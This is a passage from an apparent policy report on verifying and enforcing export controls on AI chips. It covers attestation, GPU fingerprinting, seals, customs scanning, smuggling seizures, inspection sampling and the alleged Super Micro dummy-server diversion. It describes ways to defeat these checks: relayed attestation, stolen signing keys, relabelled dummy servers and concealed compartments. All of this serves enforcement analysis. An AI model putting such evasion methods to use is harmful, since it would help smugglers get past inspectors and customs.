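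All this takes seconds on a server that is ready for it, but getting an H100 server ready takes longer. According to a reply in the *GPU authenticity* thread, the operator must put the GPU into confidential-computing mode, which isolates its work from the rest of the machine. The server also needs a recent Intel or AMD processor with a matching mode, special software to run an isolated operating system, and Nvidia's checking program. An inspector who arrives unannounced may find none of this in place, and setting it up interrupts the customer's work.

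A correct reply proves only that something with access to the secret key signed the challenge. It doesn't prove that the rest of the card is original or that the chip is in the room. According to the same forum reply, if somebody moved an SXM5 chip onto a PCIe card and got it working, the chip would still pass. A dummy could also forward the challenge to the real chip elsewhere and return its answer, unless the inspector isolates the server or times the reply closely.

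Anyone with a stolen copy of a chip's signing key could sign challenges on an ordinary computer, and the signatures would be just as valid as the real chip's. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. This matters because chip security usually protects an owner from outsiders, but under these controls the owner may be the attacker and have years alone with the hardware, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

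The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A thief with one chip's key can impersonate that chip, though inspectors might notice if the same identity was used at two sites on the same day. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could create valid certificates for chips that never existed. A register that lists every chip individually would limit this, because the invented chips would not be in it. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that identifiers extracted from retired hardware could, in theory, allow someone to impersonate a processor. The manufacturer should therefore withdraw a chip's key when the register records the chip as scrapped.

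### Fingerprints

A hardware fingerprint identifies a chip by measuring small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, so it doesn't rely on a stored secret. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), the measurement must vary enough between devices to tell them apart, and be stable enough to recognise one device over time and in changing conditions. The paper describes fingerprints as less secure than a dedicated component that protects a key, but cheaper and easier to use on a large scale.

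The idea of applying this to GPUs came partly from research on web tracking. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a script on a web page could distinguish seemingly identical devices by the relative speeds of their GPUs' execution units. A 2026 journal version by Laor and colleagues adds detection of spoofed devices.

Tee and Happel applied the idea to data-centre chips, in a paper for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Their program makes a GPU's execution units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the value it finds when its turn comes, so the values show the order in which the units got there. That order depends partly on tiny physical differences between chips. The program repeats the race over many rounds and joins the results into one long list of numbers, which is the fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, it adds up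 the absolute differences between their entries:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

A starting number, called a seed, determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so an owner can't replay an old answer. The manufacturer would measure each chip with many secret seeds before selling it, and an inspector would later use up one seed per check.

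The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of every ten runs as the chip's registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. The closest match in the records was the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they used the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

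These are good results for a first attempt, but they come from only 24 chips. The intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs. However, twenty runs on one chip provide much less evidence about other chips than one run on each of twenty chips. If each chip counts as one trial, the rule of three applies. It says that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 12.5% for 24 chips.

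Larger registers also make the task harder, because there are more pairs of chips that might look alike. There are 276 possible pairs among 24 chips and nearly 50 million among 10,000. An inspector who knows which chip to expect can avoid most of these comparisons by checking only that chip's record. That requires a cut-off for how close a match must be, which this experiment did not test. Its method always picks the nearest record, so it would match an unregistered chip to another chip's record. Setting a cut-off may be difficult, since repeated runs on the same chip occasionally differed widely.

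Tee and Happel say they do not yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to produce its answers. Registration would also occupy each chip for about 1 hour 40 minutes before it left the factory, assuming 260 seeds (one for each weekly check over five years), eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run.

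Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, also found differences between individual cards, by measuring how long each execution unit waits for data from a memory store that all the units share. Two L40 cards had almost the same average wait, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across each card's 142 units was so different that a simple classifier separated the cards every time. The average wait for each unit barely changed during an hour at full load, but the finer detail shifted. A program trained to recognise units on an idle card was only 8.5% accurate on a busy one, and 91.4% accurate after retraining, so inspectors would need to measure chips under the same conditions as at registration.

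Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that testing two cards can't show how often fingerprints would coincide among thousands. They suspect that part of the pattern comes from which execution units Nvidia has disabled. The L40's design has 144 units and Nvidia enables 142, so there are only 10,296 possible pairs to disable. If that choice supplies much of the signal, some cards in a large population will look very similar. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports stable patterns on two newer cards, but the cards were different products, which made them easier to tell apart. Neither study replicates the H200 result, which would require running the same race on a new batch of H200s.

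Even an imperfect fingerprint would make a stolen key less useful, because the thief would also have to imitate the chip. It could also help police trace a seized home-built system whose owner has scraped off every identifying number. If the chip had been measured when it was new, police could match its fingerprint to the register and identify the last declared owner.

### Seals, tags and enclosures

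Repeating these tests at every visit would be slow, so an inspector who has authenticated a server may want to seal it. A seal, such as a numbered wire loop or a sticker across the lid, should show whether anyone has opened the server since. A tag identifies the object it is attached to. The best tags contain a random feature that is hard to copy. For arms control, American weapons laboratories developed a coating of reflective particles. An inspector photographs the pattern of particles and compares it with the photograph on later visits. An inspector can check a seal or tag with a camera in a minute or two. A forger has to open the server and restore the seal without leaving a trace, or make a convincing copy.

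*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reports that Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, usually within minutes and with simple tools. The team were specialists who knew each seal well, though, and Johnston argues that inspectors detect tampering much better when they know what attacks on a particular seal look like. Data centres also have to open their servers for repairs. If 2.5% of chips fail each year, a site with 10,000 chips would break about five seals a week, and somebody trustworthy would have to replace the seals.

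O'Gara and colleagues call a seal *tamper-evident* because it lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, though it does not stop one. *Tamper-resistant* measures make an attack too expensive for some attackers. *Tamper-respondent* measures react to an attack, for instance by deleting the chip's keys when someone opens the enclosure. A seal may be enough for a company that fears being caught, but it does little against a government that no longer cares. A response that disables the chip is more useful in that case.

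Such enclosures already protect some small devices that store keys, but AI chips give off hundreds of watts of heat, and an enclosure must let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. False alarms are also a serious problem. If each chip's enclosure wrongly triggered once in ten years, a site with 10,000 chips would lose nearly three chips a day, possibly in the middle of a training run.

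A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object whose manufacturing variation gives it a repeatable response that even its maker can't deliberately copy. The counter race treats a whole GPU as something like a PUF. A simpler kind derives a key from the pattern in which memory cells settle each time a chip powers up. This protects the key when the power is off, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

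A PUF can also be built into an enclosure. The electronics measure the enclosure's electrical properties and use them to calculate a key that unlocks the information inside. Drilling through the enclosure changes these properties, even with the power off, so the electronics can no longer calculate the key. Ageing and temperature changes also alter the measurements slightly, so the designer has to allow for some error. If the allowance is too small, undamaged units lock themselves, and if it is too large, a careful intruder may get through.

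Component pairing is meant to stop someone from moving a chip to the wrong card, where it would still pass attestation. The parts compare identifiers at start-up and do not work if the combination is unfamiliar. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it partly because of reports in 2023 that assembly lines were rebuilding consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Pairing would complicate legitimate repairs, since a technician who replaced a faulty board would need permission to pair the new one. It would also take years to reach the market if it required changes to the chip's design, and chips already sold would not have it.

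## Finding chips in luggage, parcels and freight

Before an inspector can authenticate a component, customs officers have to pick out the suitcase, parcel or container worth opening from thousands that look much the same. X-rays, radio signals that reveal semiconductors, and dogs can all find hidden electronics. But ordinary luggage and post often contain electronics, so finding some is rarely enough reason to open something.

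### What the detectors sense

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through an object and measures how much comes out on the far side. For a beam of one energy, the intensity that gets through is

I = I₀e^(−μx),

where I₀ is the original intensity, x is the thickness of the material and μ is how strongly the material absorbs the beam. At 100 kiloelectronvolts, an energy within the range of baggage scanners, μ is about 0.46 per centimetre for aluminium and 4.1 for copper. A centimetre of aluminium therefore lets 63% of the beam through, and a centimetre of copper lets through less than 2%. The large metal heat sinks on AI chips appear in the image as dark blocks with straight edges.

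A single reading can't distinguish a thin piece of dense metal from a thick piece of something lighter, so many scanners take readings at two energies. Absorption changes with energy by a different amount in each element, so the two readings indicate the material as well as its thickness. Computed tomography (CT) takes readings from many angles, and software solves for μ at each point inside the bag. This gives the officer a three-dimensional image, which shows what is underneath a laptop without the officer having to take it out.

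Scanning freight requires higher-energy X-rays. Ten centimetres of steel would stop practically all of a beam at 100 kiloelectronvolts (keV), but would let through about 6% at 3,000 keV. Cargo scanners work at these higher energies and can image a whole lorry, usually as a flat picture in which the layers of goods overlap.

An intact eight-chip server is fairly distinctive in an X-ray image because it has eight identical heat sinks in two rows. A loose card is harder to identify. The plug-in version of the H100 has no built-in fan, unlike most gaming cards, but many older, unrestricted data-centre cards also lack one. To be certain, an officer has to open the box and authenticate the card.

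A nonlinear junction detector works by radio. In ordinary metal, current rises in proportion to voltage, so a radio wave that strikes it comes back at the frequency at which it arrived. A semiconductor junction, the boundary inside a diode or transistor, conducts unevenly. Its current i depends on the voltage v roughly as

i = av + bv².

If the incoming wave has frequency f, the squared term produces a signal at 2f, because cos²(2πft) = ½ + ½cos(4πft). The detector transmits at f and receives at 2f. The incoming wave supplies the energy, so the detector can find a device with no battery. The patent *Non-linear junction detector* describes another signal at 3f. Corroded metal joints can also produce harmonics, according to the conference paper *Non-Linear junction detectors*, so a rusty hinge may cause a false alarm.

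The method's range is short because the returned signal falls with the sixth power of distance. The power reaching the device falls with the square of the distance, the power returned at 2f depends on the square of the power that arrived, and the signal falls with the square of the distance again on the way back. A device twice as far away therefore returns one sixty-fourth of the signal. Tech Briefs' *Remote detection of electronic devices* puts the maximum range at about two metres and the usual range at 15 to 30 centimetres.

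In *Evaluating the practical range of harmonic radar to detect smart electronics*, Perez, Arguello and colleagues tested harmonic radar on six small devices, such as smart plugs and a thermometer. They took 170 readings of each in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. Their program detected every device out to five centimetres. Over distances up to 60 centimetres, it detected a pedometer 82% of the time and one of the smart plugs 67% of the time, but it could detect the thermometer only at short range. It falsely detected electronics in about 5% of readings of a cork and an empty can. With better antennas, the radar detected a laptop at up to two metres, the longest distance the chamber allowed.

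Perez and colleagues also explain why a stronger transmitter only partly helps. It overloads the equipment and creates noise that drowns out the signal from the device. In their tests, nothing stood in front of the targets. A smuggled card would probably be in an antistatic bag with a metal layer, and a server has a steel case, both of which weaken radio waves. The detector is therefore suited to searching places that should contain no electronics, such as a car seat or a sack of rice, but is of little use for a crate of declared computer parts.

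Dogs can search such places faster than an officer with a handheld detector. The U.S. Secret Service's *Show me* (2025) describes a course of about five months that trains Labradors to find phones, memory cards and drives, feeding them only when they succeed. In one exercise, a dog found all ten devices in a cluttered hotel room, including a memory card inside a television remote control. In a real search, a dog from the Orlando police found three tablets, a phone and a USB drive that federal agents had missed. The Secret Service requires teams to pass a test every year but does not report how often they miss devices or give false alerts.

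Suitable dogs are scarce. A police instructor quoted in Security Today's *Police Are Training Canines to Sniff Out Electronics* (2018) estimated that one in 50 has a good enough nose, because electronics smell more faintly than drugs or explosives. What the dogs smell is also uncertain. *The Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds (VOCs) Released From Mass Storage Devices* (Frank and Furton, 2020) found that trainers used anything from whole phones to lithium batteries, and that scientists had done little to validate the practice. The best comparison may be explosives dogs, which have a longer history. FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb-sniffing dog training, resources* (2025) reports that 56 teams averaged 80% in explosives searches, below the goal of 90%.

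None of this is evidence about AI chips. The Secret Service's dogs learn to ignore devices with no storage component, such as alarm clocks and lamps, so they might also ignore a bare AI chip. A complete server contains drives, so it should be easier for them to find.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one parcel in 100,000 holds controlled chips, and that a scanner flags 90% of those parcels and 1% of the others. Out of ten million parcels, 100 hold chips, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 parcels without chips. Of the 100,089 flagged parcels, only about one in 1,100 would hold chips. If officers took 15 minutes to open and check each flagged parcel, they would spend about 278 hours for every parcel of chips they found.

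A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. If a fifth of parcels contain some electronic device and the scanner can't tell those devices from AI chips, the rate is 20%, and only about one alarm in 22,000 is real.

Real parcel traffic is much larger than ten million. Nearly 1.4 billion low-value packages entered the United States in 2024 under a duty exemption that has since ended, according to *CBP has processed nearly 24 million parcels that would have been duty-free* (Baertlein, 2025). At that volume, a 1% false alarm rate would lead to 14 million needless openings a year, or full-time work for about 1,750 officers. A 20% rate would require 35,000 officers. The branch of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that staffs all 328 American ports of entry has nearly 34,000 people, according to *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026).

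Targeting which parcels to scan changes these figures far more than a better scanner could. The table shows results for the same scanner, with its 1% false-alarm rate, when it examines a narrower set of parcels. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the size of the effect.

| Parcels scanned | Number | Number with chips | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
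| All parcels | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,112 |
| One suspect route | 200,000 | 40 | 36 | 2,000 | 1 in 57 |
| New shippers on that route who declare cheap computer parts | 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 100 | 1 in 7 |
| Shippers named by an informant | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

Route, shipper and declared value each multiply the odds that a parcel holds chips. The suspect route carries 2% of all parcels but 40% of those with chips, so a parcel on it is 20 times as likely as average to hold them. Declared value helps because an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. A smuggler draws attention to the parcel by declaring the true price, but declaring $200 for a heavy card may create a mismatch that software can detect from the paperwork.

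Scanning only the suspect route produces fewer real alarms, as that column shows, because officers miss the 60 consignments that went another way. A smuggler who notices the pattern can move the other 40 off that route too. Some random scanning on quiet routes is therefore worthwhile, even though it finds little. It is also the only way a customs service can learn whether its list of suspect routes is still right.

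### How much customs services scan

Most published figures concern goods entering the United States, where CBP is looking mainly for drugs. Sabatino told Congress that CBP made over 17 million large-scale scans of sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in the 2025 financial year. It has about 405 machines, so each made roughly 115 scans a day on average. CBP keeps most of them for vehicles and shipments already picked out by an officer, a tip or its targeting software. Sabatino lists the results as 110,000 pounds of narcotics, $2.2 million in cash and 66 hidden passengers, and does not mention computer hardware among them.

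The share of traffic that passes through a scanner varies widely by type of transport. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) gives 98% of rail cars, 15% of arriving lorries, 2% of sea containers and 1% of passenger vehicles for the 2024 financial year. Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*, gives higher figures for the same year, with 27% of commercial vehicles and 8% of passenger vehicles scanned. Neither source explains the difference. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) planned to scan 70% of commercial vehicles and 40% of passenger vehicles at the crossings with Mexico by the end of September 2026.

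These figures are not enough to calculate the scanners' accuracy. The Congressional Research Service notes that CBP's data do not separate what scanners found from what dogs or informants found. Benedict, of the Government Accountability Office, adds that CBP had not clearly defined two of its three main performance measures for the equipment. More scanning also requires more staff, and CBP officials at all four field offices that her team consulted said they sometimes had too few to use the new machines fully.

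A single port can scan every container it imports. The Sun Malaysia's *Customs achieves 100% scanning of inbound containers at West Port last year* reports a claim by Malaysian customs that five machines scanned all of the port's roughly 1.42 million imported containers in one year. That is about 780 per machine a day, nearly seven times the American average. But the claim covers only containers cleared for import, and most of the port's containers are transhipments, which change ships there and go on to another country. Chips bound for China through Malaysia could travel in these containers.

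Figures for parcels are scarcer. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* reports that in 2025 officials checked one in 15,385 items imported into the European Union, down from one in 4,926 in 2022, as imports rose to almost six billion items. The drop shows how thinly customs staff are stretched when the number of cheap parcels grows. However, these checks were for whether products met European rules, so the share of items X-rayed may be quite different.

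These figures all cover imports. Enforcing American export controls requires checking goods as they leave the United States or a third country such as Malaysia, but a border built to intercept incoming drugs uses most of its machines to inspect arriving goods. A group that buys its chips in its own country would not have to take them past any of these machines.

### Seizures at the Hong Kong border

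Hong Kong's crossings to mainland China have the best public record of people hiding processors. Most of the goods are ordinary computer parts, and the usual motive is probably to avoid tax. Tyson, in *Truck with USD1.8M in smuggled electronics seized by Hong Kong Customs*, explains that Hong Kong charges no value-added tax on consumer goods, while visitors from the mainland usually pay 13% at home. These cases therefore reveal little about the trade in AI chips, but they show how people hide small, valuable electronics and how officers find them.

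Some smugglers strap chips to their bodies. PC Gamer's *Chip shortage sees smugglers cling-filming CPUs to their bodies* describes a driver and co-driver who had wrapped 256 Intel processors against their skin. Officers stopped them because they were acting suspiciously. Ten days later, a scanner at the same crossing revealed 52 more processors between the front seats of a vehicle. TechSpot mentions a man with 239 processors strapped to his body in 2023, and two people caught with old Nvidia Quadro graphics cards a few weeks later. Tyson notes that officers have sometimes spotted such couriers by their bloated appearance.

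Vehicles offer more room. The table gives four cases from official notices, the latest of them from Hong Kong Customs (2025).

| Date | Goods | Value | Hiding place | How officers found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 1,824 processors | HK$2.8 million | A car's spare tyre | Hong Kong Customs stopped the car as it left; the notice gives no reason |
| November 2023 | About 8,000 parts, including processors and memory | HK$8 million | A car boot | Hong Kong Customs chose the car by risk assessment |
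| June 2024 | 596 processors | HK$12 million | False compartments in the rear and boot of a car | Hong Kong Customs chose the car by risk assessment, then saw irregularities in an X-ray |
| November 2025 | 1,386 processors and 1,700 solid-state drives | HK$4.77 million | False compartments in two cars | Hong Kong Customs saw irregularities in X-rays |

The processors in the June 2024 case were worth about HK$20,000 (US$2,600) each, while those in the spare tyre were worth HK$1,500 each. A few hundred expensive parts in one car can therefore be worth more than thousands of cheap ones in another.

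Mainland officers use the same approach. Wccftech's *China Customs Thwart Attempt To Smuggle Thousands of CPUs, Memory, SSDs* describes a cross-border bus whose scan looked abnormal and whose altered bodywork held 1,747 processors, memory sticks, drives and other accessories. In these vehicle cases, the X-ray only had to show something solid in a space that should have been empty, not identify it as a processor. Officers already know what the inside of a car door or a spare tyre looks like, but they have no similar standard for comparing parcels.

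Larger consignments can rely on false paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Hong Kong Bust Nets Half a Million Smuggled Components Worth $4 Million* reports that a man declared 30 wooden crates as electronic screens when they held about 510,000 components worth HK$30 million. Officers X-rayed the crates and could compare the contents with the declaration. The Block's *Hong Kong Customs seizes 300 crypto mining GPUs in anti-smuggling operations* (2021) describes a case at sea, in which officers watching the waters off Hong Kong's airport saw men moving cartons from a fishing boat to a speedboat. The men fled to the mainland, leaving goods worth HK$30 million, including 300 graphics cards for cryptocurrency mining.

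Customs caught the smugglers in all of these cases, but nobody knows how many others got through, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them. The cases do suggest that officers seldom begin with the scanner. They had usually noticed suspicious behaviour, or picked out a vehicle by risk assessment, before they looked inside.

### Suitcases and containers

An AI card is much bigger than the processors in those cases. The plug-in H100 is about 27 centimetres long and has a heavy heat sink, so a courier can't tape a hundred of them to his body. If each card weighs 1.5 kilograms with some padding and an empty suitcase weighs four kilograms, a suitcase at the common airline limit of 23 kilograms holds 12 cards. A courier with two suitcases can carry 24, so two couriers could bring in all 32 chips for the small system in the earlier example.

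Ten thousand cards would take 417 such trips. An organised ring could manage that in a year with a little more than one trip a day, but it would have trouble staying hidden. If officers stop 1% of trips, the chance that all 417 succeed is 0.99⁴¹⁷, or about 1.5%, compared with 98% for the two couriers with 32 cards. The ring would lose only about four trips and 100 cards on average. The seizures matter more because investigators can get names, phone numbers and receipts from them.

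Smugglers who want complete servers need freight. An eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. A 40-foot shipping container carries around 26 tonnes, so seven would be enough by weight, though bulky packaging might require more. If officers scanned containers at random at the American rate for incoming sea freight, 2%, all seven would pass unscanned 87% of the time. But the smuggler could lose up to 1,600 chips in a single successful search.

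Freight also leaves more evidence than luggage. Seven containers of servers need a shipper, a consignee, a customs broker, insurance and somewhere to unload. A smuggler using suitcases avoids most of that, but the chips in most large servers are modules on a shared board, so anyone carrying the modules separately must find boards and compatible cooling at the destination. Plug-in cards avoid this problem, but the links between them are slower, which matters mainly for training.

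### Trackers hidden in shipments

A scanner shows what is in a box when it crosses a border, so investigators who suspect that a lawful-looking shipment will later be diverted need to follow it. *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report from August 2025, cites two people with direct knowledge of the secret use of trackers in AI server shipments. Five others in the server supply chain also knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. The five said that the trackers were usually in the packaging, but did not know who installed them or at what point on the route.

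In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the outer boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Investigators may have used different sizes deliberately, since a smuggler who finds and discards a large tracker may stop looking. Reuters could not establish how often investigators had used the method on chips. American agencies have tracked other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, for decades, but Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025) describes the use in chip shipments as relatively new.

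Trackers avoid the base-rate problem because investigators put them only in shipments they already suspect. A signal from a warehouse in Shenzhen is much better evidence than an X-ray image because it shows that the goods went somewhere other than their declared destination. But a tracker reports only its own position, and smugglers can remove it or repack the servers. Steel cases and shipping containers can block its radio, and its battery runs down while goods sit in storage. Now that the practice is public, smugglers have a strong reason to open the boxes and search them.

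American authorities also need a warrant or the company's consent to track a private firm's shipments, as Reason explains, citing *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device on a suspect's car. If they have a warrant, they do not have to tell the manufacturer. Dell said it did not know of any trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia denied installing secret tracking devices in its products.

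### Powers to search

American officers have much more freedom to search at the border itself. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts accept routine border searches of people and goods without a warrant or any particular suspicion. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this rule to officers who had taken apart a car's fuel tank. Officers can also search people leaving the country. In *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018), which concerned a traveller taking firearm parts to Turkey in his luggage, the appeals court treated enforcing export controls as a proper purpose for a border search.

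Courts have been more protective of the data on a device. In *Kolsuz*, the court held that a forensic examination of the man's phone required some individual suspicion. Under CBP's 2018 directive, an officer may look through a phone or laptop by hand without suspicion. Before connecting equipment to copy or analyse its contents, the officer needs a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion or a national security concern. Appeals courts disagree about what officers may search for without a warrant. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), one court allowed warrantless searches of a phone only for contraband stored on it, such as illegal images. Another rejected that limit in *Alasaad v. Mayorkas* (2021).

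A search for AI chips can avoid most of this dispute because the officer is looking for hardware rather than data. Opening a suitcase and reading the number on a card doesn't expose anyone's messages. Attestation is a harder case because it requires connecting a computer to a running server whose drives may hold a customer's data. Officers could reduce the intrusion by removing those drives and starting the server from a drive of their own.

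Search powers are narrower inside the country. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a dog sniffing luggage for narcotics was not a search, because the sniff revealed only whether contraband was there. This reasoning fits an electronics dog poorly, because the dog would react to a lawful phone as readily as to a controlled device, and so would reveal something about property the traveller may lawfully carry. A nonlinear junction detector has the same problem. Police generally need a warrant to open a sealed letter or parcel in the domestic post, and to get one they must already have evidence about that particular item.

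Hong Kong's law gives officers a simpler case to prove, because Hong Kong Customs can charge anyone who exports cargo that is missing from the vehicle's or vessel's manifest, whatever the cargo is. The maximum penalty is a fine of HK$2 million and seven years in prison, and altering a vehicle for smuggling carries the same penalty. If officers find processors in a false compartment, prosecutors do not have to show what the processors can do or who would have used them.

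## Inspecting the sites where chips are installed

Customs officers have a few minutes with a shipment, but a data centre may keep the same servers for years, which gives inspectors many chances to visit. An inspector can go to the address in the register, count the servers and test some of them. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring prepared for such visits by filling warehouses with fake servers, so it matters how inspectors check the servers.

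### The steps of an inspection

An inspectorate has to decide when to visit a data centre that has declared 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and which other sites can wait. It can visit risky sites more often, such as those with a new owner, a sudden rise in orders or too little electricity for the hardware they claim to run. It should also pick some sites at random, as a customs service needs to scan some parcels on low-risk routes.

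Inspectors can rarely make surprise visits, because an American officer abroad usually needs a visa and the host government's agreement. Some governments used to delay checks. Under a policy that BIS adopted in October 2022, a firm risks being put on a public warning list, the Unverified List, if its government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it. After another 60 days, the firm risks being put on the much harsher Entity List. The policy gave governments a reason to cooperate, but 60 days is still ample time for a firm to empty a building or fill it with dummy chips.

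On arrival, the inspectors confirm who is meeting them and ask the operator to stop moving hardware until the inspection is over. One of them should stand at the loading bay, because the operator could otherwise remove servers while the others sign in. If the company has several sites nearby, separate teams should count the servers at each site on the same day so that it can't present the same servers twice.

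The operator then gives the inspectors a list of every server, with its serial number and position, and they check it against the machines. Two people who each spend 20 seconds per server can check 1,250 servers in about three and a half hours. They can also read the electricity meter. The servers would draw nearly 13 megawatts at full load, while a hall full of dummies would draw almost nothing. Real servers also use less power when they are idle, so a low reading is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the servers are fake.

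Once the list is fixed, the inspectors draw a random sample from it. They wait until then because an operator who knew the sample in advance could put genuine servers in those positions. They bring their own dice or random-number generator so that the operator can't choose the sample and leave out the fakes. The inspectors then disconnect each selected server from outside networks, switch it on, run a performance test and, if the server supports it, ask for attestation.

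Finally, the inspectors check their results against the register, the seller's invoices, the scrap reports and the electricity bills. A missing server may be away for repair, but the operator should be able to show a repair order dated before the inspectors announced their visit.

### How many servers to test

Suppose a share d of the servers is fake. A server drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − d, and n draws all land on genuine servers with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore

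P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 5% of the servers are fake, testing 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, while a single test is enough if they are all fake.

| Share of servers that are fake | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The formula does not include the size of the site, so 59 tests work about as well on 100,000 servers as on 2,000. However, 5% of a large site is a lot of hardware. At the site with 1,250 servers, 5% is about 62 servers, or 500 chips.

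Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by starting from the number of items that somebody would need to steal. A standard approximation for the sample size is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items on site, D is the number that a diverter would need and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 1,250 servers and a 5% chance of failure, finding a swap of ten servers takes 324 tests. Finding a swap of four servers, which hold the 32 chips that might run one copy of a finished model, takes 659. At 15 minutes each, that is 165 hours of testing.

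Sampling is good at detecting wholesale substitution but poor at detecting a small theft that the owner has hidden with dummy chips. If the owner leaves the spaces empty, an ordinary count will find them. A site where every server supports attestation could avoid sampling by having all its chips answer a challenge, although inspectors would still have to rule out answers forwarded from elsewhere.

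The formula also assumes that the test always recognises a fake. If it does so only with probability s, then

P = 1 − (1 − ds)ⁿ,

and a test that catches half the fakes roughly doubles the work, from 59 tests to 119 when 5% of servers are fake. A test that never catches them makes n irrelevant. An inspector who reads a forged sticker on each of 2,000 dummies has done 2,000 useless tests.

An inspector may pick racks at random and test four neighbouring servers in each, since this is easier than testing four in different rows. But neighbouring servers are likely to be all real or all fake, which makes this sample less likely to include a fake. If fakes completely fill 5% of the racks, testing 60 servers from 15 racks has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of finding one, compared with about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) for 60 servers picked individually at random.

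### The Super Micro case

The Californian company Super Micro Computer builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of its founders, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The main public account of the charges is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Its claims are allegations, except for what Sun has since admitted by pleading guilty.

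Prosecutors say the three men directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for buyers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 13 May, and *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1 about speeding up orders before that date.

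As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

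Three inspections followed, each allegedly obstructed in a different way. Gerut, citing the indictment, reports that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff to handle an audit that began in late 2024. The company conducted a stricter audit in August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by setting up non-working replicas of the servers in Company-1's warehouses, which Sun expected to require about 100 people, forklift operators and a shuttle bus. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance employee was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut reports hundreds of dummies, but the Justice Department reports thousands, which fits Sun's figure better if most of the units were fake.

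The government conducted the third inspection in December 2025, when BIS sent an officer to confirm that Company-1 still had its servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer was deceived.

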